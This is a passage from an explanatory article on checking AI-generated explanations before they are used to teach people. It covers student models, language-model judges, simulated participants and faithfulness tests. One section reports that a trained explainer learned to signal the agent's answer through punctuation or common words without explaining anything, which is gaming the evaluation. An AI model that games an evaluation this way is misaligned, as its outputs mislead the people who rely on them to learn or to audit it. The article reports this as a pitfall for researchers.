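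The scores also measured how closely people reproduced the explanation's estimates, not whether those estimates were true. In the heart disease example, the influence of blood sugar is reversed, so higher blood sugar lowers the estimated risk. Doctors treat high blood sugar as a risk factor, so a learner who remembered this perfectly would probably have learned something false. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty model of either task can make the transferred explanation misleading.

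### Choices for the designer

Withholding the answer makes most sense during practice, when a slow or wrong decision does little harm. The school experiment supports this for language models, but it used familiar mathematics, and its guarded tutor changed more than access to the answer. In real work, people may need the recommendation immediately. The exercise experiment suggests they can still learn with the answer in view if the explanation addresses the choice they would probably have made. Neither study compared the two approaches.

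People who guessed first in the exercise experiment did not learn significantly more than those who got the predicted contrast, and they felt less competent and less free to choose. This was despite the fact that a guess tells the system exactly what the learner thinks, which should give a better contrast than any prediction. Asking for a guess is therefore most useful when there are no records to predict people's choices from, or when those choices vary too much for one prediction to fit. General research on learning also supports asking first, since the Harvard physics students learned more when they tried problems before seeing solutions.

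A designer can't count on learners to volunteer what they think. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students using the AI tutor Khanmigo over two years. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A model that learns about its user through conversation would have the same problem, so the lesson may have to require an answer before it continues.

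There is little evidence from agents about how much to tell novices and experts. A contrastive explanation is short because it leaves out whatever the two choices share, but a novice may not know those things. Someone who has never heard of pilates needs to learn what it involves before hearing that it beats resistance training for flexibility, while an expert can start with the difference. Educational psychologists have found a similar pattern in teaching generally, called the expertise reversal effect, in which detailed guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who already know the material. It is reasonable to apply this to lessons from agents, but the exercise and school experiments did not test it.

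The evidence for adjusting the difficulty of practice is more direct. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes an experiment in which all students had an AI tutor, but for some, an algorithm chose harder or easier problems according to their progress. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam than students who followed a fixed sequence. The result supports fitting practice to the learner, but the students were learning ordinary school material, so it doesn't show that an agent can teach concepts new to humans this way.

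When a concept comes from a machine, teachers have no record of the mistakes learners usually make, but a test before the lesson can provide one. If most players capture with the rook in the position where AlphaZero retreats its queen, the lesson can begin with the capture and explain why continuing the attack gives up White's advantage. Players who already chose the retreat could skip that explanation and move on to a harder position.

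## Checking an explanation before people see it

Comparing eight explanations with self-study would take 576 people, with 64 in each group, so developers use machines to decide which explanations to test with people. They can train a student model on the explanations and then test it, which shows whether the explanations contain something a learner can absorb and keep using. They can have a machine do the learner's task with the explanation in view, which shows whether the explanation contains relevant information. They can also check the explanation directly against the agent's behaviour and against correct answers from another source. Only these direct checks show whether the explanation describes the agent correctly and whether the agent is right.

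### What a student model can learn

Much of this work builds on a procedure from Pruthi and colleagues. They trained their agent, the language model BERT, to label film reviews as positive or negative, and it was right 93.5% of the time. Each explanation marked the 10% of a review's words that had supposedly influenced the label most. They compared seven methods of choosing those words. The methods largely disagreed, with all but one pair sharing at most 30% of their chosen words, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

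The procedure has three steps:

1. The agent labels a set of reviews, and a student model trains to reproduce the labels.
2. Another student model trains on the same reviews and labels, but with the influential words marked.
3. Both student models label new reviews without any marks, and the researchers compare how often each one matches the agent.

The value of the explanations is the difference between the two simulation accuracies.

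A student model has to be made to use the marks. Many language models have a mechanism called attention, which sets how much weight each word gets when the network forms its answer. In one version of the training, the student model pays a penalty when its attention falls on words other than the marked ones. These are the results when the student model was also a BERT network:

| Words marked during training | Simulation accuracy, 1,000 reviews | Simulation accuracy, 2,000 reviews |
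|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Opening words if positive, the next words if negative | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| The agent's own attention | 93.9% | 95.2% |

Marking the words the agent attended to helped the student model more than another 1,000 reviews did. LIME, the method that most clearly helped people in Hase and Bansal's study, made no difference to the student model.

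Attention's explanations also helped an older type of network that has no attention, so their benefit doesn't depend on training that copies attention directly. This network learned instead to predict which words were marked. After 4,000 reviews, its accuracy was 71.1% without marks, 75.8% with random marks and 78.1% with marks based on attention. More than half of the improvement therefore came from having an extra task to practise. A developer who compared explanations only with no explanations would have credited all of the improvement to their content.

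The ranking of methods also depends on the student model. Across pairs of set-ups, the average rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Pruthi and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over several kinds of student model.

They then tried a similar test on 30 online workers. Each worker studied 40 reviews with marked words, then guessed the agent's labels for 20 new reviews without marks. As in Hase and Bansal's test, the agent was wrong about half of the reviews. Average accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random words. None of the differences was significant, but with about ten people per group, only a very large effect would have been. The result doesn't refute the ranking from the student models, but it doesn't suggest that people would benefit in the same order.

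### Why the explanations have to disappear before the test

The third row of the table shows a deliberate version of the leak described earlier, in which the position of the marks reveals the agent's answer to anyone who can see them during the test. When the marks were removed, the student model did worse than a model that had never seen marks, because it had learned to attend to words that didn't matter.

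An explainer can learn a code that signals the agent's answer, even if nobody designs one. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, describe an earlier system that trained an explainer to help a reader who could see the explanation while predicting the agent's answer. The explainer sometimes learned to pick out only punctuation or very common words, which signalled the answer without explaining anything.

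Removing the explanations leaves a loophole. An explanation that listed every number in the agent's network would let a student model copy the agent perfectly but would be useless to a person. Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by allowing only formats people can read and including student models built differently from the agent.

### Training the explainer

If a student model can score explanations, a developer can also use the score to improve them. Fernandes and colleagues did this with an adjustable explainer. A network's attention comes from many separate units called heads, and each head gives every word a score. Their film-review network had 48 heads, and the explainer combined them as

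importance of a word = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ₄₈s₄₈

where s₁ is the score from head 1, and so on. The weights λ can't be negative and add up to 1, and the method sets many of them to exactly zero. A last step turns the results into shares of the whole review.

Training alternates between the student model and the explainer. The student model takes a small step towards matching the agent's labels and the explainer's marks. The program then measures the student model's errors on other reviews, without marks, and calculates how a slight change in each λ would have reduced them. It adjusts the weights accordingly and repeats the process. The agent never changes, since the aim is to explain it as it is.

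After training on 500 reviews, student models matched the agent 81.7% of the time without explanations, 84.8% with the best of five fixed methods and 91.5% with the trained explainer. With 2,000 reviews, the explainer's lead over the best fixed method shrank to about 1.4 percentage points. The lead was also small for pictures of everyday objects, at 83.1% against 82.5% with the fewest examples. On a third task, judging the quality of translations, a fixed method did slightly better than the trained explainer when the student model had the most examples.

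The researchers also compared the explanations with people's own. For film reviews, they used an existing collection in which people had marked the words that justified each label. The trained explainer scored a marked word above an unmarked one 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the best fixed method. For pictures, three volunteers ranked four kinds of explanation by how closely each matched the way they would explain a similar decision, and the trained explainer came first.

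This is partly reassuring, because training an explainer to help a machine could have produced a code that only machines can use. But the volunteers didn't try to predict the agent's answers, and they didn't learn anything from the explanations. Matching what people would have said anyway is also an odd goal for teaching, because if an agent has noticed a sign of a category that people overlook, a good explanation should mark something they would not have chosen.

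### Letting a machine do the person's task

A person may want to use an explanation for something other than predicting the agent's next answer. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a program on the task the person will face, using the same information the person will have. In one task, the program had to work out whether the agent's output would rise if a particular feature increased. The researchers then gave the task to 80 people, with 20 people receiving each kind of information. Like LIME, SHAP lists a weight for each feature, but it calculates the weights differently. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature.

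| Information shown | Program, 16 practice examples | Program, 1,000 practice examples | People, 15 practice examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| No explanation | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The program correctly identified LIME as the only useful explanation. When the task was instead to detect a fault in the agent's training data, SHAP and the GAM helped both the program and people, while LIME helped people little if at all. An explanation that suits one purpose may therefore be useless for another.

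The program's score was a poor guide to how well people would do. With almost the same amount of practice, it scored 25 points higher than people did using LIME. Chen and colleagues think that many people, but not all, worked out how to use the weights. The check is most useful for ruling explanations out. If a program with 1,000 practice examples can't find the answer in an explanation, a person with 15 probably can't either, unless they know something relevant that the program doesn't.

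The explanation stays in view, so the method can't measure learning. This also weakens a third comparison, in which the program's results matched Hase and Bansal's finding that LIME helped people most. Their participants predicted new cases without seeing explanations, while the program could see the explanations.

### When a judge and a student model disagree

Language models make this kind of check easier because they can do a task from written instructions without special training. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared such a machine judge directly with student models. The agents were three small language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The judge, GPT-5 mini, received an agent's answer to one question and predicted the agent's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer.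 Hong and Roth trained the student models on the agents' answers, with or without explanations, then tested them without explanations.

For one of the agents, Llama, the explanations changed the share of exactly correct predictions by these amounts:

| Explanation | Change for the judge (points) | Change for the student model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +15.3 |
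| The most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 | −1.0 |
| Llama's explanation, written after its answer | +3.2 | +0.5 |
| The influential text, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | −0.7 |

The two checks agree about the step-by-step reasoning but not about the influential sentence. This is probably because the judge, according to the prompts in the paper, was given the questions but not the passage. A quoted sentence therefore gave the judge new text, whereas the student model already had the whole passage. Even a randomly chosen sentence improved the judge's predictions by 4.5 points. A judge should have everything the learner will have, or explanations will score higher for supplying information that the learner already has.

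The results also depend on which model is the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the judge, the gain from the influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning remained large at 17.9. For another agent, Mistral, explanations written after the answer helped the student model slightly more than step-by-step reasoning did, although they had been much less useful to the judge.

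Asking a judge to rate an explanation is a weaker check than asking it to predict something, because the rating task doesn't reveal when a rating is wrong. In the circuit trial, the texts that taught people nothing measurable had received high ratings.

### Simulated participants

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, could replace the human participants in five published studies. They gave 14 models adapted versions of the studies' tasks and compared how the models and the original participants ranked the explanations. The rank correlation averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 across the studies.

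In the study closest to teaching, by Warren and others, people learned to predict whether a drinker was over a blood-alcohol limit. They scored 63.6% after studying counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% without explanations. Kenny and colleagues invented a rule with five unnamed features to test 14 models, because the models might already have known the blood-alcohol formula. Eight of the models put the three conditions in the same order as people did, and 13 had a positive correlation with people's results.

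There are only six ways to order three conditions, so a random order would be an exact match one time in six and give a positive correlation half the time. Eight exact matches are well above the two or three expected by chance, but related models tend to make the same mistakes, so the 14 results aren't independent tests. The models could also see the examples and explanations at every question, while the people had to answer from memory.

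Kenny and colleagues point out that a model can get everyone's scores wrong and still rank the explanations correctly, as long as

difference between its errors < difference between people's scores

People scored 2.2 points higher with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. Suppose a model simulating them scores 10 points higher than they did with counterfactual explanations and 13 points higher with causal ones. The model would then score 0.8 points higher with the causal explanations and wrongly rank them first. Simulated participants therefore become less reliable as the difference between explanations shrinks, which is also when human trials need to be larger.

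Collecting more answers from the same model doesn't solve this problem. With 100 answers per condition, the models reproduced about 93% of the pairwise comparisons in their own full results, which shows that a model's ranking is stable but not that people would agree with it. Matching people on one task also doesn't guarantee a match on another. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the conditions in the same order as people in the teaching study, but its ranking had a correlation of −0.50 with people's in a study where they used explanations to improve a classifier. The researchers recommend using such models alongside tests with people, not in place of them.

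### Good advice, good descriptions and shared mistakes

An explanation can help a learner by describing how the agent decides, or by giving good advice about the task that isn't specific to that agent. To separate these effects, Hong and Roth gave a judge one agent's step-by-step reasoning and asked it to predict a different agent's answers. On average, an agent's reasoning improved predictions of that agent's answers by 21.5 points and predictions of other agents' answers by 19.6 points. About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore had little to do with the particular agent. Most of it probably came from accurate remarks about the passage, which the judge couldn't see.

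Good advice may be enough for someone who wants to do the task, but not for someone who has to decide when to overrule the agent.

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers change what it names and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. Concept amplification changes a network's activations, and plug-in evaluation changes the wording of a prompt. If the explanation marks important words in a text, researchers can delete them and measure how far the agent's confidence falls. LIME did best when Pruthi and colleagues ran this deletion test, although it had been one of the least useful methods for teaching student models. Deleting words leaves broken text unlike the text the agent was trained on, so part of the fall in confidence may be unrelated to the words' importance. Either way, a developer can't assume that the explanation that looks most faithful will teach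 best.

An explanation can also be faithful and easy to learn but teach something false. In an invented case, a classifier judges from photographs whether moles are cancerous. It is usually right, but it has wrongly learned that small moles are harmless. A lesson teaches this rule clearly, along with sound advice about colour and shape. The test has 100 moles. The classifier judges 80 correctly, but the other 20 are small cancerous moles that it calls harmless.

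| Learner's results (invented figures) | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 moles that the classifier gets right | 56 | 60 |
| Correct on the 20 that it gets wrong | 14 | 2 |
| Correct answers in total | 70 | 62 |
| Answers that agree with the classifier | 62 | 78 |

With only two possible answers, a learner who is wrong about one of those 20 moles agrees with the classifier. If a is the change in correct answers where the classifier is right, and b the change where it is wrong, then

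change in real score = a + b

change in agreement = a − b

Here a is 4 and b is −12, so her real score falls by 8 while her agreement with the classifier rises by 16.

This lesson would probably pass the automated checks. A student model that learned the rule would match the classifier more often, and a judge would predict the classifier's answers better. The lesson would also pass a faithfulness test, because making a mole look larger in the photograph would change the classifier's answer.

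A biopsy, in which a laboratory examines tissue from the mole, would reveal the classifier's mistake about small moles. Labels from doctors who looked at the same photographs might not, since the doctors could make the same mistake. The check also has to cover moles that nobody suspected. If doctors took biopsies only when the classifier flagged a mole, there would be no results for the cases it missed, and the researchers would need to follow those patients for years instead.

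Even with biopsy results, the overall score can hide the damage. Suppose only five moles in 100 are small cancers, and the learner's success rate for each kind of mole stays the same. Her overall score would rise from 70% to about 72%, even though she would miss 90% of the small cancers instead of 30%. Researchers should therefore include extra cases that the agent gets wrong and report the scores on them separately.

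### An order of checks

Costs vary with the subject, but a developer could usually work in this order:

1. Apply the explanation by hand to a few cases, and use software to check any claims that it can verify. Working through one small circuit would have exposed the reversed instruction in the circuit trial.
2. Ask at least two language models to predict the agent's answers with and without the explanation. Include random explanations and one that deliberately leaks the answer, to make sure the check can tell them apart from real ones.
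3. Change what the explanation names and see whether the agent responds. An explanation that fails may still be useful advice, but nobody should present it as an account of the agent.
4. Train several kinds of student model and test them without the explanations. Schut and colleagues' teachability filter was a check of this kind.
5. Compare the agent's answers with an outside key, especially in cases where the explanation goes against what experts believe.
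6. Try the surviving explanations on a small group of people, then run a full trial with an unaided test.

No machine check has yet replaced testing an explanation on people. The student models trained on hundreds or thousands of examples, whereas a person may see 20, and the models had no prior beliefs about chess or moles that could lead them to misread an explanation. Simulated participants may share some of those beliefs, but they can't show what a person will remember. A model has the whole lesson while it is in the prompt and loses all of it when a developer removes it, whereas a person may remember half of a rule a few days later. In the Island Game, remembering half of a rule may have been worse than never learning it.
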